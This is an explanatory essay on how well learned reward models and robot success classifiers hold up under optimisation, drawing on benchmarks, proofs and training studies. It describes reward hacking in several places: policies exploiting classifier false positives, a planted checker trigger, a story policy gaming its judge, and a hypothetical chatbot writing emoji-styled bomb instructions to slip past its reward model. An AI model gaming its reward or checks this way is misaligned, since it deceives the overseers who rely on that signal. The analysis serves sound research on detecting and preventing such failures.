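Soares was writing before language models could answer everyday moral questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that GPT-4 should have made researchers such as Soares more optimistic. He separates two problems: obtaining an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and building a system that pursues the outcomes this function rates highly. In his view, researchers at Soares's institute used to expect both to be hard, and GPT-4 showed that the first was easier than they had thought. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model that handles text and images whether an outcome is good, and use its answers as the function's ratings.

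Barnett argues that developers can get GPT-4's judgments about human values in a form they can use. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values. His argument also requires more than GPT-4 containing knowledge of them, since a system could have that knowledge and still lie or stay silent.

This is a good answer to the problem of missing labels. People have written a great deal about dolls, robots and faked happiness, so a language model trained on their writing would almost certainly rate a world full of smiling machines as bad, even if nobody had labelled that outcome. In a simpler example from robotics, a vision-language model can already infer from the instruction "put the cup on the shelf" that the gripper's position isn't the goal.

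Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, and that the hard part was getting a goal into a system's preferences. Barnett had already set that part aside. Another commenter objected that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short specification of human values, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. This comparison fails for a reward model, which can be asked to judge states ten times a second, far more often than a person could be phoned.

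Vojta Kovarik's reply is more relevant to rewards. He asks whether the system's respect for human preferences would survive much more *optimisation pressure*, for example if a capable agent ran for a long time. The same question applies to a language model that judges outcomes. Suppose it misjudges one outcome in 10,000. It would agree with people on nearly any list of test questions. But if an agent compares a million outcomes and picks the one with the highest score, about 100 of them are misjudged, and the agent will pick a bad one if the judge scores it highest.

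Barnett is right that labels no longer have to contain everything about what people value. But his evidence comes from ordinary questions and instructions, so it is much weaker for outcomes that a search has selected for their scores. Robots also face a more basic limitation, since a model can have an accurate concept of an inserted peg and still be unable to see whether the peg is in the hole.

### Test sets that differ more and more from training

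Developers can measure part of how well a reward model generalises by testing it on states that differ from the training states in known ways. Each wrong rule for "the cup is on the shelf" in the table below could pass the test in its row but would probably fail the test in the next row.

| What is new in the test | A wrong rule that could still pass |
|---|---|
| Frames from the training attempts | The picture closely matches one from training |
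| Attempts on the same morning | The cup's morning shadow falls on the shelf |
| Days, lighting and backgrounds | Something white is on the shelf |
| Objects and tasks | The arm has returned to its resting position |
| Robots and laboratories | The object is at least partly where it should be |
| Labellers | Any mistake that both groups of labellers make |

The order is only approximate. Moving a camera can reduce the model's accuracy more than changing the task does, and new labellers could judge any of these states.

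Harder tests also contain fewer independent cases. If a classifier must work in any laboratory, the relevant sample size is the number of laboratories, not the number of frames. By the rule for tests without a failure, a classifier that works in eight laboratories out of eight could fail in up to 31% of all laboratories. This bound assumes that the eight are a random sample, but in practice they are the ones that published their data.

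### Fourteen sources of robot attempts

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, September 2026) is the broadest test so far of models that judge whether a robot has succeeded at a task. It contains 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources, twelve of which used real robots. Each attempt has an instruction, a recording or a few still frames, and a label of success or failure from whoever collected the data. In most earlier tests, all the attempts came from one project and many of the failures were artificial, so a model could score well by recognising how the developers had created the failures. In *FailBench*, three-quarters of the failures happened naturally.

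Of the thirteen models tested, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, averaging 0.77, or roughly one wrong answer in four. Guessing scores 0.50. The five models trained to detect robot failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63, below every general-purpose model except the smallest.

Navasardyan and colleagues also ran the model from which each specialist had started, with the same prompt and settings:

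| Specialist | Specialist's balanced accuracy | Its base model's |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five scored lower than their base models, but two of the differences are too small to be meaningful. Guardian nearly tied with its base model overall. It beat its base model on both sources from its own developers, but scored 0.596 to the base model's 0.639 on the other eleven sources that contain both successes and failures. The extra training seems to have improved Guardian on its developers' data and made it worse on other data.

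On Lee and colleagues' own test, their model RoboReward had the lowest error of 22 models. The comparison here may be slightly unfair to RoboReward, because they trained it to give one of five grades and this test requires a yes or no. Even so, anyone who chose it as a judge because of that earlier result would probably have done better with an ordinary vision-language model.

A high published accuracy can mean very little if most of the test examples have the same label. RoboFAC's reported accuracy was 80.6%, on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. At the original proportions, those results would give an accuracy of 81%, almost exactly the published figure.

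What a model had to see to judge an attempt affected its accuracy more than which robot it was watching. The models did well when an object had visibly moved to the right or wrong place, but none scored above 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts. Navasardyan and colleagues also read through some of the best open model's reasoning and found that it tended to call unclear attempts successes. In one case, an apple fell before it reached the bowl, but the model's written check described it as clearly visible inside. This evidence is only suggestive, because they read a small share of the errors and followed no fixed procedure. If the tendency is real, it matters for a reward, where mistaking failure for success is worse than the reverse.

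Some of the errors come from the picture rather than the judge. When Gemini first marked the region needed to judge the outcome and then judged only that part of the image, its average rose by 2.3 percentage points. The change corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. HIL-SERL's walkthrough recommends the same kind of close crop for a single task, where a person can choose the region once and check it.

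### A judge at home and away

An average of 0.77 is not the limit of current models, since the test left out the strongest ones. *RoboJev*, from October 2026, includes some of these. Its developer, Josef Chen, trained an open model with 27 billion parameters on about 52,600 attempts. He compared it with its base model on identical images, and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on fewer images:

| Test | Attempts | RoboJev | Base model | GPT-6 Astra |
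|---|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out attempts by a familiar type of robot | 268 | 95.2% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| Only the two tasks absent from its robot training | 80 | 92.5% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Unfamiliar laboratories and robots | 459 | 78.2% | 79.4% | 77.8% |

These are balanced accuracies. Most of RoboJev's fall from 95.2% to 78.2% probably reflects harder videos rather than unfamiliarity, because GPT-6 Astra, which had no special training on the familiar robot, fell by almost as much. RoboJev's lead over its base model is a fairer measure of generalisation. That lead was 7.1 percentage points on the familiar robot and 1.25 points on the two new tasks, a difference of one attempt out of 80, and it disappeared in unfamiliar laboratories. The robot training clearly helped in familiar conditions, but there is no good evidence that it helped beyond them.

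The results may also slightly overstate RoboJev's performance, because Chen inspected the test sets during development. GPT-6 Astra helped to label some of the training videos, so the two models may make some of the same mistakes.

The model's probabilities were also less reliable in unfamiliar laboratories. Chen divided the predictions into ten ranges and compared the average prediction in each with the actual share of successes. The average gap was 3 percentage points on the familiar robot and 15 in unfamiliar laboratories, where the model often gave successes too low a probability. A threshold chosen on the familiar robot would therefore miss many successes elsewhere, even where the model ranked the attempts correctly. The problem was worse for *Robometer*, which had a ROC-AUC of 0.82 on the same 459 attempts but a balanced accuracy of only 60% at a threshold of 0.5. Labelling a few dozen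 attempts from the new laboratory would help to set a better threshold, and would take far less work than retraining.

Chen also tried to preserve what the base model could already do. On some of the training data, he penalised the new model when its predictions differed from the base model's. In unfamiliar laboratories, the ROC-AUC was 0.890 with this penalty and 0.847 without it. This is promising, but he trained each version only once.

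### Detecting unfamiliar states

If a classifier can't be right about every state, it could still flag unfamiliar ones for a person to judge. The most common method is to use an ensemble, as in FRESH, and distrust its predictions for states on which its members disagree.

Agreement between the classifiers is informative only if they have learned different rules. Ten networks trained on the photographs in the tank story might all learn brightness, since it is the easiest rule to learn. All ten would then classify a photograph of an empty wood as containing a tank, with high confidence, if it was taken in the weather they associate with tanks, and their agreement would be misleading.

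In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) made several copies of one pretrained language model, gave each a new final layer, and trained each on a different random half of people's comparisons between summaries. They then used disagreement among the copies to choose which comparisons people should label next. The resulting models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

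To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained another ensemble on labels from a model whose exact probabilities they knew, so that they could calculate the true error on every example. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that ranking the examples by disagreement also ranked them by error. They suspect that the ensemble's members were too alike because they all came from the same pretrained model. These models were small by current standards, but the explanation would apply to any ensemble built this way, including one based on a single vision-language model.

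Using models from different developers helps somewhat. The models in FailBench mostly made different mistakes, and any two models' errors overlapped by 28% on average. But a majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. Excluding two models that called almost everything a failure, the other eleven all misjudged the same 59 attempts, so measuring disagreement among them could not have flagged those attempts.

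Taylor and colleagues review other methods. A Bayesian classifier keeps a range of plausible values for its parameters, so its predictions could be less confident for pictures where the answer depends on whether light matters for recognising tanks. But it needs a parameter for the importance of light, and designing a model with the right parameters is hard. An active learner keeps every rule that fits the labels and selects pictures whose labels would eliminate some of them. In Taylor and colleagues' version of the story, it would select a picture of an American tank on a sunny day. Existing methods of this kind usually need either a very simple set of possible rules or future states that resemble the training states.

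*Conformal prediction* gives the classifier a way to abstain. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.2 on 95% of held-out states. For each new state, the system then lists every label that meets this threshold. A state with a 0.95 probability of being good gets only the label "good", while a state with a 0.6 probability gets both labels and goes to a person. If new states come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the list will include the correct label about 95% of the time.

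That condition fails in the situations where a warning would be most useful. The classifier in the tank story might give an empty wood a 99% chance of containing a tank, and the list would then contain only the wrong answer. The guarantee also applies only on average, so all the errors could fall on one kind of state. Even when it holds, Taylor and colleagues consider a 95% guarantee too weak for systems in which a single mistake could be catastrophic.

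A system could instead flag states that look unlike anything in the training data, but this has the same weakness as Soares's system that asks about the wind. It could flag a new poster on the laboratory wall, which changes thousands of pixels but doesn't matter, and miss a memory card that is one millimetre short of its slot, because that changes very few.

Abstaining also creates work for people during training. If the classifier abstains on 1% of states, a robot that acts ten times a second leaves a person 360 states to label each hour, which takes about six minutes at one second each. At 20%, the person would need two hours to label the flagged states from each hour of practice. The developer could give flagged states a fixed reward instead, but the right value depends on the reward formula. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, giving flagged states 0 discourages the robot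 from finding new ways to succeed. If the reward is $\ln p(s)$, 0 is the highest possible reward, so giving it to flagged states would lead the robot to seek out the states that the classifier cannot judge.

Developers can test a detector before relying on it by leaving one kind of state out of training, such as every attempt with a blue cup. They can then count how many of those states the detector flags and how many familiar states it flags by mistake. If it misses most of the blue-cup states that the classifier gets wrong, a person should keep watching whenever the objects change.

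## Why a passed test can fail once a policy is trained

Even if every state an agent meets is of a familiar kind, a very low error rate may still be too high. If only 1,000 of 1,000,000 states are good, a classifier that accepts 99% of the good states and 0.1% of the bad ones will accept 990 good states and 999 bad ones. It is wrong about 1,009 states, or about 0.1% of the total, but about half of the states it accepts are bad.

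The accuracy of 99.9% means little when good states are so rare. Demonstrating a false positive rate of 0.1% takes the 3,000 bad states calculated earlier, and whether that rate is low enough also depends on how rare good states are. If 1 state in 10 were good, 99% of the states that the same classifier accepts would be good.

Training a policy then changes how often each state occurs. The policy gets no reward in the 998,011 states that the classifier rejects, so it learns to reach the other 1,989, and it gets the same reward in the 990 good ones as in the 999 bad ones. If reaching a good state requires a precise insertion and reaching a bad one only requires holding the memory card at a certain angle to the camera, the policy will probably learn to hold the card at that angle. A held-out test measures how common such bad states are in the labelled data, which can be very different from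 how easily a policy can reach them.

### A small lead can grow

Suppose that an untrained robot's attempts end in a false positive 1% of the time, in a real success 0.1% of the time, and otherwise in a failure that the classifier recognises. The false positive and the success both earn 1, and the failure earns 0. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple kind of policy that has one adjustable number $\theta_i$ for each outcome $i$ and converts these numbers into probabilities $p_i$. Training changes them at the rate

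$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $r_i$ is the outcome's reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. Both rewarded outcomes are above average, so both numbers rise. But each rises in proportion to its own probability, because a policy gets the most practice at what it already does. The false positive's number therefore rises ten times as fast at first, and the gap keeps widening.

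Solving the equations for this example shows that real successes rise from 0.1% of attempts to about 0.6%, then fall. The average reward keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement. By the time the classifier accepts 90% of attempts, false positives outnumber successes by about 250 to 1.

A real network uses the same weights for many outcomes, so learning one affects the others. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive the exact condition under which the wrong share of accepted answers grows. It depends partly on the effect in the robot example: the more common wrong answers are among the accepted ones, the more strongly training reinforces them. It also depends on whether the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones favour accepted wrong answers over correct ones. These changes can favour either,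 so learning to answer correctly can sometimes reverse the drift towards false positives.

A policy can return to the classifier's mistakes because a trained network gives the same picture the same score every time. If the errors were instead random at each visit, every bad state would have a 0.1% chance of acceptance each time, and none would be worth seeking out. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect automatic checkers for language models, reports that random errors multiply the learning signal by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. For the classifier above, that is $1 - 0.001 - 0.01 = 0.989$, so learning would be about 1% slower.

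The survey describes an experiment in which researchers planted such a mistake. When the checker wrongly accepted answers with the trigger "python", the trained model got 0.6% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a planted trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Unplanned mistakes can have the same effect. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a checker fine-tuned to judge maths answers did well in static tests, but training against it eventually collapsed.

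### When a low error guarantees a good policy

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study when a low test error guarantees a good policy. They use the term *error-regret mismatch* for cases where the reward model has a low average error but the policy that is best according to the model has high regret. Lukas Fluri summarizes the main results on the forum LessWrong.

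The theory covers rewards for a state and an action together. A reward for states alone is the special case in which the action makes no difference. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\hat R$ the learned one, and $D$ the distribution of state-action pairs used for training and testing. The error is the average size of the mistake, as a fraction of the range of the true reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)|}{\max R - \min R}\right].$$

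If both rewards are always 0 or 1, this is simply the share of pairs that the model gets wrong. The regret of a policy $\hat\pi$ compares its true expected return $J$ with the best and worst possible:

$$\text{Reg}(\hat\pi) = \frac{\max_\pi J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}{\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)} .$$

Given an error limit $\epsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, the distribution $D$ is *safe* if, for every reward model with an error of at most $\epsilon$, every policy that is optimal for that model has a regret below $L$. A single reward model for which this condition fails makes $D$ unsafe, even if no one is likely to train that model.

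The first result is that if $D$ gives every state-action pair a positive probability, then $D$ is safe for some error limit above zero. As the average error shrinks towards zero, the error on each pair must shrink too. Eventually the learned reward is so close to the true one that the best policies under the learned reward are also good under the true one.

The difficulty is how small the error has to be. Fluri and his co-authors prove that $D$ is safe if

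$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2} \cdot \frac{\text{range of } J}{\text{range of } R} \cdot \min_{(s,a)} D(s,a) \cdot L .$$

Suppose that there are a million equally likely pairs and that the allowed regret is 0.1. The range of returns can be at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the range of rewards, so in the most favourable case those terms cancel out. The limit is then

$$\epsilon < \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \times 0.000001 \times 0.1 \approx 0.00000007,$$

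or about 7 in 100 million. For a model that answers 0 or 1, one wrong pair in a million already gives an error 14 times as large, so the guarantee applies only to a classifier that makes no mistakes at all. To demonstrate such a low error rate by random testing, a developer would need about 42 million labels without a mistake. It would be quicker to label all million pairs, and then nobody would need the model.

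The formula includes the smallest probability because a low average error still allows a large error on any one pair. A model with an average error of 0.1% could be completely wrong about 1,000 of the million pairs and right about all the others. A sharper analysis could improve the bound by at most a factor of $\sqrt 2$.

### Bad policies that the labels barely cover

Developers usually fix the error limit $\epsilon$ in advance, at 1% or 5%. Fluri and colleagues show that for any fixed limit, many realistic data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least $L$ and the state-action pairs it visits together make up less than $\epsilon$ of the labelled data.

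The proof uses a single reward model that matches the true reward everywhere except on the pairs that the bad policy visits, where it gives the highest possible reward. Those pairs are so rare in the data that the model's average error stays below $\epsilon$, so it would pass any test based on average error under $D$. But under this model the bad policy earns the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy can score higher.

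Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Its reward model has learned from many labelled answers that refusals are good and instructions are bad. But the chatbot could write the same instructions in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and hardly any labelled answers use that style. The reward model could score instructions in this style highly with almost no effect on its test error, and the chatbot could then learn to write them that way.

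Sometimes no choice of labelled data is safe. Suppose the error limit is 0.1% and there are 1,000 bad policies, no two of which visit the same state-action pair. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them has a share of 0.1% or less. Labelling more of that policy's data would leave a smaller share for the others. This example fits chatbots better than robots. A chatbot has a huge number of possible answers to any prompt, so a thousand bad styles are easy to imagine. A robot's attempts mostly start from the same position, so a thousand policies without a pair in common would need a thousand different first movements.

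These results are about the worst case, as Lukas Fluri says. The proofs show that a low test error can't rule out the failure, but they don't show that the failure is common. The analysis treats training as a black box and doesn't estimate how likely it is to produce the harmful reward model. Deep learning often does better than the worst case. For example, a network trained on many bomb instructions labelled bad will probably recognise most of them with emojis added too. The summary calls the results "weak evidence" that current techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use, which seems fair.

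The paper also gives an exact test of whether a distribution is safe, as a list of linear inequalities. But writing them down requires the true reward function, so the test can't be used when that function is unknown and has to be learned.

### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

The usual reply to all this is that developers don't let the policy go anywhere it likes. In chat systems they start from a *reference policy*, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from it. The policy then maximises

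$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a form of *regularisation*. For a single reply to a prompt, the best policy has a simple formula:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat R(y)/\lambda}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With a reward of 0 or 1, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted reply by the same factor. The penalty therefore prevents the growth seen in the robot example, where a lead of 10 to 1 became 250 to 1. With the penalty, the lead would still be 10 to 1 at the optimum. But the penalty doesn't reduce the share of accepted replies that are bad.

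Suppose the million states at the start of this section are equally likely replies to one prompt, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of an accepted reply by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. The classifier accepts about 98% of the trained policy's replies, compared with 0.2% before, and half of those accepted are still bad. Training has been very useful, since good replies have risen from 0.1% to 49% of the total, but false positives have risen by the same amount.

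Fluri and colleagues prove that regularised training has similar problems in the worst case. If the data have full coverage and the error is small enough, the trained policy will be better than the reference policy, unless the reference was already optimal for the penalised true reward. But for any fixed error limit, the data are unsafe if they barely cover some worst possible policy. For chat systems, where the labelled replies usually come from the reference policy itself, the data are unsafe if every prompt has a bad reply that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Most prompts probably have such a reply, because there are so many possible replies.

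That last result is less of a concern for a reward classifier than for the models it was developed for, which learn from comparisons and can give scores of any size. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, a reward model has to score a one-in-a-billion reply about 2 points above the alternatives to make it common. A classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1 can multiply the reply's probability by at most 22,000, so the reply stays rare, at about 1 in 45,000. Using the log-odds as the reward removes this limit, because log-odds have no upper bound.

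Moya and colleagues give a more general reason why regularisation can't be relied on to remove false positives. If the correct and incorrect answers that the checker accepts traded places, every reward would stay the same, and so would the whole course of training, including the effect of any penalty. A method that uses only the training records would therefore make the same changes in both cases, and if those changes reduced wrong answers in one case, they would reduce correct answers in the other. For the same reason, nobody can detect false positives from these records alone, however detailed they are. New labels of whether accepted answers are correct would distinguish the two cases.

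A strong penalty also holds back good replies as much as bad ones. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models with penalties of five strengths and rated the results with a separate, larger judge. The weakest penalty gave the highest rating and the strongest gave by far the lowest. A developer who relies on a penalty for safety may have to give up most of the improvement training was meant to bring.

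### Accuracy and results in language models

The theory doesn't establish how often a reward model with a good test score produces a bad policy in practice. Most of the experiments use language models, and nearly all of them measure *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better reply the higher score. Pairwise accuracy differs from accuracy on good-or-bad labels because it depends only on the order of the scores. A model can therefore get a perfect result even if it scores every reply, good or bad, above 0.85. The closest equivalent for a reward classifier is ROC-AUC.

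Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels. They treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it used a copy, and how strongly this correlated with the copy's accuracy. The correlation was 0.75 for *best-of-N sampling*, in which the reward model picks the best of several replies from an unchanged policy. It was 0.64 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run without a penalty. Copies with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different results.

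In the *RewardBench 2* test, a reward model must pick the one correct reply out of four. In the paper of the same name, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared scores on the test with results on other tasks. For best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models, the correlation was 0.87. For PPO with 17 reward models, very low scores were a warning sign, but every model that scored between about 50 and 68 led to a similarly good policy. This held only if the reward model and the policy came from the same line of models and had trained on similar prompts. Otherwise results dropped sharply, and some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy.

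The correlations were much weaker in the experiments by Shang and colleagues, who trained each of four language models with 13 public reward models. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative, even when they measured accuracy on the prompts they used to train the policy. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a considerably worse predictor.

The difference from the 0.64 above probably comes from which reward models were compared. The ten in the 2024 study had the same design and differed only in how many of their labels were wrong, so they made similar kinds of mistakes in different amounts. The 13 public models came from different developers, who used different data. Accuracy is a better guide for choosing between two versions of one classifier than between two unrelated classifiers.

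Even among versions of one model, the most accurate doesn't always produce the best policies. Raychev and colleagues saved a judge of short stories at several points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced better policies than a later one with 82.3%, so choosing by validation score would have picked the worse version. They also compared judges that reasoned before answering with judges that answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the policies trained against them reached a lower peak rating in seven of eight comparisons.

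That result needs caution because the ratings came from another learned judge, which also answered at once and came from the same family of models. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the quick judges' policies in only 42. In one setting, 94% of the stories by the more highly rated policy began with the same line. A human reader would probably object to that repetition, so the policy may have been exploiting the judge that rated it.

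### Why a more accurate model can teach more slowly

Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to false positives. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training depends on how much the rewards for the policy's own replies differ from one another, which accuracy does not measure. If a model scores three typical replies 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 in the right order, it ranks them perfectly, but the policy learns almost nothing because the scores are so close.

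They measure this with the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's replies to a prompt. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the average variance, so if the average variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds for any reward model, however accurate.

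They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained some reward models on the policy's own replies, some on replies from a public dataset, and some on a mixture of the two. They also built a reward model that ranked replies perfectly but gave them scores with only small differences.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on the dataset's replies |
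|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's replies | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on the dataset's replies | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, small differences | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfect ranking than with less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's replies. The negative correlation is based on only a handful of models and is largely due to the perfect-ranking model, which Razin and colleagues built to demonstrate the slow rise. It also describes early training. When they trained for longer against an imperfect model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. An average of accuracy and variance predicted improvement better than either alone,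 with a correlation of 0.94.

The variance of a 0-or-1 reward is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the share of attempts that the classifier accepts. If a robot never succeeds, a perfect classifier gives it 0 every time, so the variance is 0 and the robot learns nothing. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the variance is 0.001. When operators of HIL-SERL help the arm until a third of its early attempts earn the reward, they raise the variance to 0.22, which no improvement in the classifier's accuracy could do.

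The table also shows that testing on replies from the dataset instead of the policy can reverse a ranking of reward models. The model trained only on the dataset was among the best on the dataset's replies and the worst on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that models with this pattern worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, saw no consistent benefit from testing on replies from the model they were about to train. Their reward models had all learned from the same replies, so there was less reason for any of them to do well on one source and badly on another. The quality of the test replies mattered more. For PPO, the most informative tests were those where the reward model had to distinguish very good replies from middling ones, probably because a policy produces more good replies as it trains.

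### Errors that do no harm

A test that counts every reward error equally includes some that make no difference to the trained policy. Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by how they affect a policy during training.

An error does little harm if the wrong reward is still below the policy's current average, because training still makes that outcome less likely. For example, if a robot's average reward is 0.4, training discourages dropping a card whether the drop is scored at 0.1 or 0. The error does matter if it gives the best available outcome a below-average reward, because training then makes that outcome less likely.

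An error also does little harm if the policy almost never produces the wrongly scored outcome and training is limited. Shang and colleagues prove that if such outcomes start out improbable enough, the policy stays close to the one that the true reward would have produced. How improbable they have to be depends exponentially on the length of training, so a rare false positive that is harmless in a short run can dominate a long one. This result is compatible with the theory of error-regret mismatch, in which rare outcomes cause all the harm, because that theory assumes that the policy ends up optimal for the learned reward.

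Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose the best outcome has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the policy is much more likely to produce the mediocre one. Training favours what a policy already does, so the policy first concentrates on the mediocre outcome and can stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre outcome as bad prevents this. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to follow two instructions at once, one much easier than the other. When the model earned half a point for each instruction, it sometimes learned only the easier one. It could learn both when it earned a point only for following both.

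This is an argument for good-or-bad labels, which give no credit for a half-inserted memory card. But they require a policy that sometimes succeeds from the start. If the policy never follows both instructions, the all-or-nothing reward is always 0, and it is better to start with partial credit.

The researchers then tried a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes about replies scored below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement was still below 0.4. Sorting errors by the harm they do is sensible, but no one has yet turned it into a reliable test.

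### When held-out accuracy is still informative

A low test score is almost always informative. Malik and colleagues call accuracy "a prerequisite" for good training, though not a guarantee of it, and the low-scoring reward models in their PPO experiment support this. Lee and colleagues also found a strong positive correlation between held-out accuracy and how well policies learned in simulated robot tasks. However, in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), a success classifier became less precise after about 300 updates of the policy it was rewarding.

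A good test score is most informative when nothing will be optimised against the model. The 0.95 correlation for Meta's heart classifier was measured without such optimisation. Ranking finished policies is a similar use, as long as none of them was trained against the same classifier.

If something does optimise against the model, the test is still useful as long as there is a limit on how much more common a false positive can become. Best-of-N sampling has such a limit. The reward model can only choose a reply that is among the $N$ samples, so it makes any reply at most $N$ times as likely. With a reward between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty, the limit for a single reply is $e^{1/\lambda}$. The table shows what happens to a policy that initially gives a bad but accepted reply 0.1% of the time:

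| Use of the reward model | Largest possible increase | Most false positives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training with $\lambda = 1$ | 2.7 times | 0.3% |
| Best of 16 | 16 times | 1.6% |
| Training with $\lambda = 0.2$ | 148 times | 15% |
| Training with $\lambda = 0.1$ | 22,000 times | No useful limit |
| Training with $\lambda = 0.05$ | 485 million times | No useful limit |
| Training without a penalty | Unlimited | No useful limit |

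This helps explain why accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N sampling much better than the results of PPO. Malik and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05 in their PPO runs, which would be far too weak to give a guarantee even if their rewards had been limited to 1.

A developer can use these limits to plan a test. To keep the false positive rate below 1% with best-of-16 sampling, the rate among the policy's ordinary replies must be below about 0.06%. Confirming this takes roughly 4,800 independently sampled replies without a false positive. The replies have to come from the policy and prompts the developer will use. If the policy is trained with a weak penalty or none, no number of labels collected beforehand gives a comparable limit, because the trained policy can spend nearly all its time in states the test hardly ever sampled.

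## Testing the reward model on the states its policy reaches

A developer can supplement the labels collected before training by letting the policy train for a while, then having people label the states it now reaches. Training makes the classifier's most harmful errors easier to find. In the previous section's example, the classifier wrongly accepted about 0.1% of bad states, such as a memory card held at a misleading angle to the camera. If half of the trained policy's accepted attempts end in such states, a random sample of ten accepted attempts has a 99.9% chance of including at least one that does.

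### Train, sample, label, repeat

Each round has five steps:

1. Train the classifier on all the labels collected so far, then train the policy against it for a fixed time.
2. Freeze both, and record new attempts by the policy.
3. Draw a random sample of the attempts that the classifier accepted, and a smaller sample of those it rejected, to look for missed successes. People label both samples without seeing the scores.
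4. Compare the results with a pass mark written down before the first round. If the classifier passes, stop.
5. If it fails, add the new labels to the training data and start the next round.

To pass, the classifier might need 90 accepted attempts with no bad ones, and it might get at most five rounds to do so. If 5% of the attempts it accepts were bad, it would pass a given round 1% of the time, so its chance of passing any of the five is at most 5%. With a single test, about 60 attempts would be enough to keep that chance at 5%. If the classifier fails all five rounds, a person continues to judge the robot.

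Each round needs a new test sample because the old one has become training data and the policy has changed. Suppose the first round's labels teach the classifier to reject cards held at the misleading angle. It will then do very well on the first round's attempts, but the policy may learn to earn the reward by covering the slot with the gripper instead. Nobody knows in advance how many such errors are easier for the policy to reach than a real success.

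A passing test result applies only to the policy that produced the attempts. If the robot keeps learning against the classifier, the states it reaches keep changing, so the developer needs to test again.

### Treating every visited state as bad

Some methods retrain the classifier on states the policy visits without asking anyone to label them. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, in which the user provides only examples of success. In the simple form that Luo and colleagues describe, the algorithm adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's training data with the label "bad", then retrains the classifier after each round of practice.

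VICE limits exploitation because a policy that keeps returning to a false positive also keeps producing examples of it that are labeled bad. It collects whichever near misses the policy finds, whereas Johannsmeier and Narang had to think of near misses themselves, such as a memory card seated unevenly.

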